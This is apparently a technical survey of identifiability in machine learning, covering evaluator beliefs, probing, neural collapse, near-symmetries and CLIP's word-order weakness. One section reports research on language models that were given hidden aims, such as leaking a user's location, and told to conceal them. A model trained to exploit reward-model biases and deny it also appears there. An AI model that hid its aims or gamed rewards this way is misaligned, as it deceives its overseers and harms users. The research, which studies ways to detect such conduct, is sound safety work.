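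Designers can interpret an evaluator's feedback more accurately if they know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that evaluators watched on video. The hand was in front of a ball, but some evaluators approved because they thought it was holding the ball. A designer who knows this can treat the approval as feedback on grasping the ball rather than on hovering in front of it.

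The earlier results on rewards assumed that evaluators see everything relevant. Lang and Forré drop that assumption and describe behaviour by a list of features, such as whether a program has a security vulnerability. Let λᵢ(ξ) be the true strength of feature i in a piece of behaviour ξ, εᵢ(o) the strength that the evaluator perceives in an observation o, and Rᵢ the value that the evaluator places on the feature. Then

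true value of ξ = Σ λᵢ(ξ)·Rᵢ and feedback on o = Σ εᵢ(o)·Rᵢ.

Adding some R′ to R leaves all feedback unchanged exactly when Σ εᵢ(o)·R′ᵢ = 0 for every observation o shown, where εᵢ(o) is how strongly the evaluator perceives feature i. The ambiguity is the set of changes in the true values that such an R′ can cause. If designers place no restrictions on R, the ambiguity disappears exactly when the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of perceived ones. The evaluator can then be wrong about particular cases without creating ambiguity, as long as the perceived features vary enough overall and the designer knows what the evaluator perceived.

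In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code. The table lists the feature strengths the evaluator perceives and includes a fifth piece that they add later.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 (missed) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E (added) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

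D contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. With only A to D, the first column is all zeros, so the feedback is consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding E, whose vulnerability the evaluator notices, determines all four values. Suppose that validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. The evaluator then scores D at 2 and E at −3, and the difference is the −5 for the vulnerability. A designer who assumed that the evaluator had noticed everything would see two programs with the same features and very different scores.

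An assumption about symmetry can also remove ambiguity. Lang and Forré describe a two-by-two grid containing a button and a movable hand, where the evaluator values pressing the button when the hand is over it. The evaluator watches from below and sees only the horizontal positions, but can tell when the hand presses. Suppose the designer knows that only presses can matter. A reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image still has no effect on the feedback, because the two look the same from below and the evaluator considers them equally likely. The feedback therefore cannot rule out this reward, but assuming that mirror images have equal rewards would.

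Now suppose the designer also assumes that the evaluator does not care how the scene is rotated or reflected. That leaves only three unknown values, for pressing when the hand and button are in the same cell, in neighbouring cells or diagonally opposite. Feedback on three sequences determines them:

- The hand always starts diagonally opposite the button, so a sequence of three immediate presses reveals the diagonal value.
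- A sequence in which the hand first makes a move that the evaluator cannot see, then presses twice, reveals the value for neighbouring cells.
- A sequence in which the hand moves into the button's column and then presses reveals the value for the same cell.

Here the symmetry is in the evaluator's values, not the training objective, so it reduces the number of candidates instead of leaving them tied. If the evaluator did care about orientation, assuming this symmetry could lead the designer to the wrong values.

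The designer does not need to know the evaluator's exact features. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the evaluator also gives the right values if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, perhaps prompted to interpret observations as a typical person would. They have not tested this proposal, and it does not avoid the ELK problem, because some system must already reliably supply the true features of behaviour that people cannot assess.

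### Training models to admit faults and hidden aims

Recent experiments test whether training language models on simple admissions makes them honest when they could easily conceal the truth. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply accurately.

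They tested the model on four long tasks in which its instructions included a hidden aim, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep that aim secret. Afterwards they asked it about its aims. The original model always denied having a hidden aim, which gave it an F1 score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and claimed to have a hidden aim in at most 1 per cent of cases where it had none. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the aim's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The fine-tuned model admitted its hidden aims but still pursued them about as often as the original model did.

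A model that had learned only to say what its questioner already believed would have denied the hidden aim, so the results suggest that something closer to honesty generalised. Reduced obedience could also explain the confessions, since confessing meant breaking an instruction. On a separate test, the model's compliance with developers' instructions when users contradicted them fell from 72 to 61 per cent after the training. Li and colleagues think reduced obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

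One variation shows how much the details of the training data matter. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied as context, it revealed no details of its hidden aims on any task. The training seems to work mainly when the model admits mistakes that it would make itself.

The second variation separated honesty from truthfulness. Li and colleagues chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the improvement in honesty disappeared when the training admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's apparent belief, and much of it returned when they matched that belief but not the facts. Developers who label answers by what they know to be true may therefore fail to teach honesty on questions where the model sincerely disagrees.

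In these tests, the model's instructions stated the hidden aim. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which a version of Llama 3.3 70B had learned during training to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that is off while the model answers and on when it reviews its answer. They call the reviewing model an "honest persona".

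Dietz and colleagues recognised that a reviewer trained on labels anyone could infer from the answer might learn only to imitate an outside reviewer. They therefore gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers produced under both a neutral prompt and a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour, told it which were which, and had it write the training reviews. The adapter had to produce the same verdict without the comparison.

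| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on the ordinary model's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter trained on the concealing model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The last adapter saw no training examples about exploiting rewards or related faults, so its result is good evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of misbehaviour. The gap between this adapter and the ordinary Llama model suggests that the adapter uses information unavailable to an outsider, but the ordinary model was not trained as a reviewer. The comparison would be fairer if it had the same training. The written reviews are better evidence because they often named the particular invented bias that the model had exploited.

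It is less clear that the adapter reads the states that produced the original answer. In the best versions, the adapter was also on while the model reprocessed its answer for review, which altered those states. When Dietz and colleagues switched it on only after the answer, leaving the original states intact, average accuracy fell from 96 per cent to between 85 and 87 per cent. They trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of this difference.

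In both experiments, honesty generalised further than the training labels required. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which rules out only certainty. The experiments were easier than the weather reporter's problem in one respect, because the models had to reveal their own instructions or learned habits rather than facts about the world that their evaluators would misjudge.

In tests on smaller models, Dietz and colleagues also found that honesty did not generalise to fabricated statistics. Adapters trained on other faults were very poor at detecting them. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, a model that calls the figure correct could be honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, and training for honesty alone would not expose the error.

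## Distinctions a network keeps although its objective ignores them

Methods for eliciting latent knowledge can work only if a network holds information that its training never rewarded it for reporting. In the earlier two-feature model, hidden units can distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1) even when the output does not. A network that summed the two features in its first layer would have the same loss, but its later layers would produce the same values for both inputs. A symmetry of the objective therefore doesn't determine whether a network loses a distinction internally, or at which layer.

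### What a probe shows

If a probe predicts a property accurately on new inputs, the representation contains that property in a form the probe can read. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a more powerful probe might succeed.

Exact erasure is rare in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard model with random starting weights and smooth activation functions almost surely gives every prompt a different representation at its last token, both before training and after any finite number of gradient steps. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their representations is a real-analytic function of the weights (a power series describes it near every point). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Some weights give the two prompts different representations,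 so the function is not zero everywhere. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same representation. For these models, it is more useful to ask how easily a probe or a later layer can read a distinction than whether the distinction is present.

Chance is also too low a baseline for a probe's accuracy, because a probe can score well above chance on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed AlexNet, an image network, before any training. The pictures showed large letters made up of small ones. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent by chance. A score of 40 per cent after training would still be far above chance, but training would have made the letter harder to identify from that layer.

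A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, and probes of networks trained on mixed tenses scored about the same. Much of this information came from the networks' word embeddings, vectors that represent individual words and had already been trained on other text. In a separate comparison without the tense restriction, starting with random embeddings lowered the scores to between 60 and 63 per cent.

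### Features that a task does not need

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Each network learned to classify one of the three. After training, probes decoded that feature more accurately than before, unless their accuracy had already been perfect. They decoded the other two features less accurately than before, though still above chance. In AlexNet, the unneeded features became harder to decode from layer to layer, but the same decline occurred in the untrained network, so measuring the effect of training requires comparing the same layer before and after.

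In another experiment, two features both predicted the label perfectly, so the labels gave no reason to prefer either. The networks still represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. Probes of untrained networks found the same order. Training sometimes made the less strongly represented feature harder to decode, even though it predicted every label. Probing an untrained network therefore takes little compute and helps estimate a part of its inductive bias that can't be determined from the formula for the loss.

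A bias towards easy features can outweigh the objective. Hermann and Lampinen built 32-bit inputs in which one half carried a feature that a single layer can compute and the other half carried one that requires exclusive-or. The harder feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but networks relied more on the easier one even when it matched only 80 per cent of the time. Probes could read the easy feature even when it was useless for the task. They could read the hard one reliably only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet individual bits remained about 80 per cent readable even when their feature did not predict the label, so a network can keep the inputs to a feature without computing the feature itself.

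### Neural collapse and hidden classes

Image classifiers seem to erase the differences between images with the same label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven data sets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the representations of images with the same label converged on their average. The averages for different labels became equally distant from their common centre and from each other. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. In the limit, it would erase every difference between two training images with the same label.

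A simple model explains why collapse lowers the loss. Suppose the network could give each training image any representation of a fixed length. For a given final layer, the loss on an image would depend only on its representation and its label, so images with the same label would share a best representation. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that deep networks approach this model. When the loss includes a penalty on squared weights, the weights that minimise it give an approximately collapsed last layer, though training may not reach those weights. The collapse at this minimum becomes more exact as the network gets deeper.

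Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested how complete the erasure is. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the five merged labels until the usual measures showed collapse.

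Next they tried to recover the ten original classes. They reduced the representations in each of the five groups to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and divided each group into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier on the full representations to predict the cluster. The classifier identified the original class of more than 93 per cent of test images, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. They used the original labels only to match clusters with class names, but they had to know that each group contained two classes.

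The two findings are compatible because measures of collapse compare the variation within labels with the variation between them. Suppose a representation is a single number. Dogs lie near 10.1 and airplanes near 9.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, while images with another label lie near −10. The variance within the merged label is about a ten-thousandth of the variance between labels, which looks like almost complete collapse. But dogs and airplanes are still 20 standard deviations apart, so a classifier can separate them almost perfectly.

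In Yang and colleagues' network, the ten clusters formed during training, before the representations drew together into five, so they are not just left over from the random starting weights. They were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The network probably keeps classes such as dogs and airplanes apart because they have little in common and require different features to recognise. Results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, when the labels were groups of similar classes, but the classes within each group separated much better when the groups were random. The architecture also matters, since the hidden CIFAR-10 classes appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design.

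A network that collapses on its training images may not collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. In several settings, networks that collapsed more in training performed worse on test data or new tasks. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. The model preserves variation within a species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

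### Before and after SimCLR's projection head

The content–style theorem predicts that contrastive training will remove from the final code any information that the image alterations change. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method in which a small network, the projection head, turns the encoder's output h into a second vector, z. The loss acts on z, not directly on h, and users discard the head after training.

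Chen and colleagues trained probes with a hidden layer to predict from h or z how an image had been altered. Both vectors had 2,048 numbers, and SimCLR's training had included all the alterations.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Before the head (h) | After the head (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or corrupted with noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
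| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The head removed almost all readable information about rotation, but much of it remained in h, the head's input. This makes sense because the loss reaches the encoder only through the head. Once the head's output, z, stops depending on some direction in h, changes in that direction no longer affect the loss, so the gradient does nothing to remove them. The retained information is useful, since a linear classifier recognised objects more than 10 percentage points more accurately from h than from z.

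The theorem's prediction failed for colour, which probes could still read from z with 97.4 per cent accuracy. Because the measurements don't include an untrained encoder as a baseline, they show how much the head removed but not how much training added to or removed from h.

Later measurements support the view that the head discards distinctions the objective ignores. *Self-supervised learning of Split Invariant Equivariant representations* (2023) reports that R² for predicting an object's rotation fell from 0.50 before SimCLR's head to 0.23 after it, and from 0.41 to 0.23 for VICReg, another method of this kind. But some of the apparent loss depends on the probe. In *Substance or Style* (2023), a probe with a hidden layer of about 16,000 units, applied to SimCLR's final layer, was about 11 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on a detailed test of how images had been altered.

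### Two ways to learn the same maze

Different objectives can lead similar networks to emphasise different symmetries of the same task. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two standard reinforcement-learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the return from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and estimates returns only to guide those adjustments.

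A symmetry of the decision process consists of a map g on states and a map h on actions that preserve the rewards and the transition probabilities:

r(s, a) = r(g(s), h(a)) and P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), h(a), g(s′)).

An action symmetry instead links any two states with the same best action. Take a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, a reward of 1 for reaching it and a discount rate of 0.9.

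| Cell | Value | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.9 | Up or right |
| Top left | 1 | Right |
| Bottom right | 1 | Up |

Reflecting the grid across its diagonal swaps the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, and "up" with "right". These two cells have the same value but need different actions. Moving right is a best action in both left-hand cells, although their values differ.

The main experiment used pictures of a maze in which an agent makes six two-way choices to reach the goal. The DQN and PPO networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both solved the maze. Halvagal and colleagues then compared each network's representations of different states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In DQN, similarity was high for states linked by a symmetry of the maze and low for states with the same best action. PPO showed the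 reverse pattern.

Halvagal and colleagues attribute this to what each method has to learn. DQN predicts returns, which in this maze depend mainly on the distance to the goal. With a discount rate of 0.99, a wrong move and the move back lower the return by only about 2 per cent, so returns differ much more between near and distant states than between actions in one state. PPO's policy depends only on how the actions in a state compare. Adding the same amount to the return of every action leaves that comparison unchanged, so the policy part of PPO's objective ignores distance. PPO also estimates returns, which requires the distance, and it uses the same layers to do so. Its estimates were less accurate than DQN's, which suggests the policy part shaped those layers more.

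DQN and PPO also collect data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third method, SARSA(n), which learns returns like DQN but collects data like PPO. In a smaller maze, its representations showed the same pattern as DQN's. This is good evidence that the objective matters more than how the agent collects data.

DQN can represent symmetric states very similarly and still distinguish between them. About 38 per cent of the symmetric pairs have different best actions, so a network that solves the maze must tell the states in those pairs apart. Halvagal and colleagues did not train probes to test which distinctions remained readable. They found a similar but weaker pattern in Pong, where DQN's representations of mirrored screens were only slightly more similar than those of random pairs.

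Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether this difference between DQN and PPO affects learning on new tasks. They trained each method on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong), then continued training on another with a new output layer. The earlier training raised DQN's final score in five of the six pairings, though by only 0.01 in one of them, and raised PPO's in one. DQN clearly failed to benefit when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, and Halvagal and colleagues point out that the direction of the mirror symmetry differs between these games. But it also differs between Breakout and Pong, where DQN improved slightly. The evidence that symmetry caused the better transfer is weak, because the experiment used three random seeds and did not test PPO with the missing symmetry added.

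Halvagal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, text descriptions of a small maze in six formats. States with the same best action had similar representations in all six. States linked by a symmetry of the maze stood out clearly only when the prompt showed the maze as a tree drawn in text characters, and to a lesser extent when it listed the connections in order. Shuffling the list removed this effect, although the information was the same. The weights were the same throughout, so a finding about a language model's representations under one prompt may not hold under another.

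### When every layer shares the symmetry

A symmetric output can also constrain the hidden layers. A network f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). For example, a network that outlines objects should rotate the outlines when the picture rotates. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that if a whole network is equivariant, each layer is too, for some way of transforming the hidden units. The conditions are:

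1. The network is exactly equivariant for every input, not just for the training data.
2. The first layer's weights can absorb a transformation of the input, and the last layer's weights can absorb one of the output. Linear transformations meet this condition in ordinary feedforward networks.
3. After the removal of inactive and duplicate units, the function determines the weights up to symmetries of the hidden layers, such as reordering units.

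The proof begins like the argument about the letter task. If we change the first layer to apply g to the input, and the last layer to undo g's effect on the output, the new network computes the same function as the original. By condition 3, its weights differ from the original weights only by a symmetry such as a reordering of hidden units. Transforming the input must therefore have the same effect on each hidden layer as reordering its units.

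Reordering a layer's activations preserves the information in them. Suppose one hidden unit detects cars facing left, another detects cars facing right, and the output adds the two. Mirroring a picture of a left-facing car changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but leaves the output at 1. The car's direction can't be recovered from the output, but it can be recovered from the difference between the units. A single unit that responded equally to both directions would also satisfy the theorem, but would lose the direction. The theorem therefore restricts how a distinction can appear in the hidden layers, but does not determine whether it appears.

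Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty for failing to respect left–right mirroring. In networks with tanh activations, some first-layer filters were symmetric and others came in mirrored pairs. Mirroring an image swapped the responses within each pair, sometimes with a change of sign, so the first layer still distinguished the image from its mirror image. In a network with an attention layer, two of the eight heads swapped roles in a similar way. These are visual examples from small networks and don't measure how often this happens.

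Condition 3 is the main limitation. Mathematicians have proved versions of it for tanh and some other activation functions, but it remains open for deep networks with the common ReLU activation and for the softmax attention in transformers. The theorem also does not cover skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and are used throughout transformers. It therefore does not yet apply to standard language models.

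### What favours erasure

A network is most likely to erase a distinction when the objective penalises it and acts directly on the layer that contains it, as with rotation in SimCLR's final code. In classifiers, a weight penalty, greater depth and long training after the last error all push the final layer towards erasing distinctions. A network is also more likely to lose a distinction if computing it would take several steps, if the two cases look alike, or if an easier feature predicts the same label.

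A network is more likely to keep a distinction that its objective ignores when the distinction is already readable with the starting weights, when it must be computed as a step towards something the objective rewards, or when later layers can cancel it before it reaches the loss. Most of the evidence comes from image networks, and no experiment has varied all these conditions together. We can rank distinctions by how likely they are to be erased, but we cannot calculate how much of each will remain.

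How developers could correct an error depends on whether the last hidden layer retains the relevant distinction. If it does, training a new output layer may restore the distinction in the output, as the linear classifier did for CIFAR-10's hidden classes. If it doesn't, developers would have to read from an earlier layer or retrain the network on data where making the distinction lowers the loss.

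## Distinctions that affect the loss only slightly

Exact symmetries are rare in real data, because large data sets contain exceptions, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach. A single exception can make the correct solution the only minimum of the loss, but training takes a limited number of steps and may stop before it reaches that minimum. A near-symmetry is a transformation that changes the objective so little that training may not respond to the change.

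Suppose that in the two-feature model each feature is 1 or −1, and that x2 equals x1 in 99.9 per cent of training examples and −x1 in the rest. The loss now has a single minimum, at the correct weights (1, 0). Gradient descent from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 20 steps to get close to (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the loss from 0.5 to less than 0.0006. Getting halfway from there to (1, 0) takes about 3,500 more steps, because the loss curves about a thousand times less in that direction. Stopping after 100 steps would remove 99.9 per cent of the loss, but the model's output for the input (1, 0) would be about 0.51, almost the same as under exact symmetry.

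### The identifiability modulus

Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, measure how wrong a model can be when its loss is close to the best possible. They study masked prediction, in which a model fills in the hidden parts of a text or image from the visible parts. BERT, an early language model, learned this way. Let p be the true distribution of the data, q the model's distribution, and D(p, q) the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the minimum. The ε-identifiability modulus is

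A(p, ε) = the largest distance between p and any q with D(p, q) ≤ ε.

If A(p, 0) = 0, then p is exactly identifiable. For positive ε, the modulus gives the largest error possible when the loss is near-optimal. Cai and Shi mostly measure this error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. The modulus compares only these distributions, and models with close outputs can still have very different representations.

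Suppose half of all documents are code and half are prose. A model has learned each kind perfectly but assumes that 90 per cent of documents are code, so its total variation error is 0.4. Let β be the true probability that a document is code, given its visible part, and β′ the model's probability. Bayes' rule gives

β′/(1 − β′) = 9 · β/(1 − β),

because the model starts from odds of 9 to 1 instead of even odds. Its excess loss for that visible part is

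β · log(β/β′) + (1 − β) · log((1 − β)/(1 − β′)).

The table gives this loss in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| Visible part | β | β′ | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be code or prose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Almost certainly code | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0013 |
| Almost certainly prose | 0.001 | 0.0089 | 0.0058 |

When the visible text shows whether a document is code, the wrong assumption about how common code is adds, on average, less than 1 per cent as much to the loss as it does otherwise. The total divergence between the two distributions is always 0.51 nats, but part of it comes from the visible text and part from the hidden text given the visible text, and the masked-prediction loss includes only the second part. The error would still matter if the model wrote documents from scratch, because nine in ten would be code.

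### Exponential mode blindness

Cai and Shi call this problem mode blindness, where a mode is a separate region of the data, such as code. Their theorem for two modes has two main conditions:

1. Each mode has a true weight of at least c₀.
2. Once enough of the data is visible, it nearly always reveals the mode. With n visible parts, the probability of the wrong mode is at most e^(−κn), except in a fraction of cases no larger than e^(−c₁n).

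Suppose every mask leaves at least v parts visible, where v is large enough for the second condition to apply. If a model errs only in the mode weights, and those weights lie between c₀/2 and 1 − c₀/2, its excess loss is at most C·e^(−cv), where c is the smaller of κ and c₁, and C is at most 6/c₀². At that level of loss, the modulus is at least (1 − c₀)/2. Setting c₀ = 0.2 in the example allows weights from 0.1 to 0.9. As v grows, the excess loss from a wrong weight shrinks exponentially, but the largest possible error remains at least 0.4.

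A second theorem does not assume that the visible part reveals the mode. It shows that the excess loss from a wrong weight is proportional, up to constant factors, to the average of β(1 − β) over all masks. The value of β(1 − β) is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 when one mode is 99.9 per cent certain.

Heavily masked examples can therefore provide most of the information about mode weights. If a fraction π of examples hide everything and the loss scores the hidden parts jointly, a model with excess loss ε has total variation error at most √(ε/(2π)). With π = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.07. Masks that leave only a few parts visible also help correct the weights. The bound does not apply to BERT, because its loss scores each hidden token (a word or part of a word) separately. With everything hidden, that loss would measure only how well the model predicts each token's frequency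 at each position.

Common training methods differ widely in how often they use such masks. Methods that hide a fixed share of each text never produce them when the text is long. Some diffusion models for text draw the share at random. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, one example in 1,024 hides all of a 1,023-token text. Capping the share below 1 makes such examples exponentially rarer as texts get longer.

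Cai and Shi tested the theory on sequences of 1s and −1s with two equally common modes, one mostly 1s and the other mostly −1s. For sequences of 1,023 values, they calculated the largest excess loss from assuming a weight between 0.25 and 0.75 for one mode. This loss fell from 0.14 nats when no values were visible to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷³ nats when 767 were visible.

They then used gradient descent to learn the weight for sequences of 63 values, starting from 0.4. With 31 values always visible, the weight had reached only 0.400006 after 100,000 steps. When just one value was visible in a tenth of the examples, the error halved in 776 steps. Everything except the weight was fixed at its correct value, so the experiment does not show how a neural network would behave while also learning the modes.

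The mode of real text may become clear more gradually than the theorem assumes. Cai and Shi trained classifiers to tell code from prose, and German from English, using different amounts of text. Between 12 and 256 tokens, a power law described the remaining uncertainty better than an exponential did, and doubling the text roughly halved the uncertainty. Imperfect classifiers could explain part of this result. If the pattern is real, a wrong mode weight raises the loss on real text more than the exponential bound suggests, and training is more likely to correct it.

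### Left-to-right prediction

Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so their training always includes tokens with little context. The excess losses on all the tokens in a document add up to the divergence between the data distribution and the model's. In the code-and-prose example, that is 0.51 nats per document, regardless of length. Left-to-right prediction is therefore not mode-blind in the strict sense. If a model's expected loss per document is within ε of the minimum, its total variation error is at most √(ε/2).

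However, the signal is easy to miss. Most of it comes from the first few tokens, when the text could still be either code or prose. Averaged over a 1,000-token document, the wrong weight raises the loss by only about 0.0005 nats per token. Excluding the opening of each document from the loss would remove most of the signal.

### Word order in image-text models

Contrastive image-text models are evidence of near-symmetry in large trained networks. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training makes each image's code similar to the code of its own caption and dissimilar to the codes of the other captions in the batch. Word order matters for this task mainly when two captions in a batch use nearly the same words in a different order.

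Suppose this happens for one image in a thousand. An encoder that ignores order cannot distinguish the two captions, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on that image. Averaged over all images, the increase is only 0.0007 nats.

In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a set of more than 50,000 tests in which a model has to pick the correct caption for an image. They also fine-tuned a version of CLIP, called NegCLIP, on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. They made these by swapping words or phrases within each caption, and also added similar images to each batch.

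| Test | Wrong captions | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Order (COCO) | Four reorderings of the caption | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Order (Flickr30k) | Four reorderings of the caption | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP scored above chance on every test, so it does not ignore order completely, which is what one would expect from a near-symmetry. Other models had different weaknesses. BLIP scored 88 per cent on attributes but was generally near chance on relations involving verbs, and Flava scored only 25 per cent on relations.

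Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and asked models to find the right caption for each of 5,000 images. Accuracy fell substantially for some models, although the paper describes the drops as marginal. CLIP's first choice was right 50 per cent of the time with normal captions and 34 per cent with shuffled ones, and BLIP's accuracy fell from 81 to 69 per cent. Both models could still do much of the task without word order. The drops may also overstate how much word order helps, since neither model had trained on shuffled text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work by Tejankar and colleagues, who trained with unordered words in place of captions and found little harm to image classification.

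The hard negatives account for most of NegCLIP's improvement. Averaged across types of relation, CLIP scored 59 per cent, CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images 64 per cent, and NegCLIP 80 per cent. But hard negatives make a distinction matter to the loss only where they test it. NegCLIP stayed at 50 per cent on "to the left of" and "to the right of", perhaps because few captions in its training data used those phrases.

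### Information that the comparison does not use

CLIP's encoders can preserve a distinction even when CLIP fails to use it to match images with captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) studied binding, the ability to link each attribute to the right object. They trained linear probes on computer-generated scenes of two coloured shapes to predict the colour of a given shape from CLIP's image code or text code alone. The probes were 96 per cent accurate for images and 100 per cent for text, where chance was 12 per cent. But CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 58 per cent of the time.

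The probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, and probes of those encoders still reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. In a more convincing test, they left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the text codes before comparing them with the image codes, using captions with swapped attributes as negatives. This raised matching accuracy on new examples from 58 to 95 per cent. A linear map cannot add information about the scene, so the codes must already have held most of what the task needed.

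Binding is a retained distinction. Each encoder represents it, but differently, and the original objective does little to align the two. Before the transformation, the image and text probes relied on very different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.20. After it, the similarity was 0.75. The matrix also raised accuracy on ARO's relation test, which uses real photographs, from 63 to 82 per cent, though it slightly worsened the classification of single objects.

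### Tests that change one detail

Newer models of this kind still do poorly when images differ in only one detail. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) paired synthetic scenes with edited copies, for example with the colours of two objects swapped. The edits changed only 8 per cent of the pixels on average. Each image has its own caption, and a model passes if both correct image–caption pairs score higher than both incorrect ones. A model that assigned scores at random would pass 16.7 per cent of the time.

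All 22 models with separate image and text encoders scored below that, and the best scored 13.9 per cent. They did better when the edit changed one object's colour (17 to 52 per cent) than when two objects exchanged colours. On those exchanges, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8 per cent or less, and DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed captions, scored 18.6 per cent.

Delisle and Perona interpret the very low scores on exchanges as a systematic preference for the wrong arrangement, but indifference would also explain them. A model that barely responds to the edit will score the same caption higher for both images, so it will nearly always fail. The 16.7 per cent baseline assumes that the four scores are random, which they would not be for such a model.

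They also conclude that the benefit of training on hard negatives in the text does not carry over to this test, since NegCLIP scored only 7.0 per cent. But the CLIP model of the same size scored 4.4 per cent, so the training may have helped slightly.

Models that process the image and text together can do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5 per cent of a sample of 200 tests, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 12 and 13 per cent. These models chose between options in a prompt, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other models. Delisle and Perona did not test the leading models of late 2026.

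### Measuring what a distinction is worth

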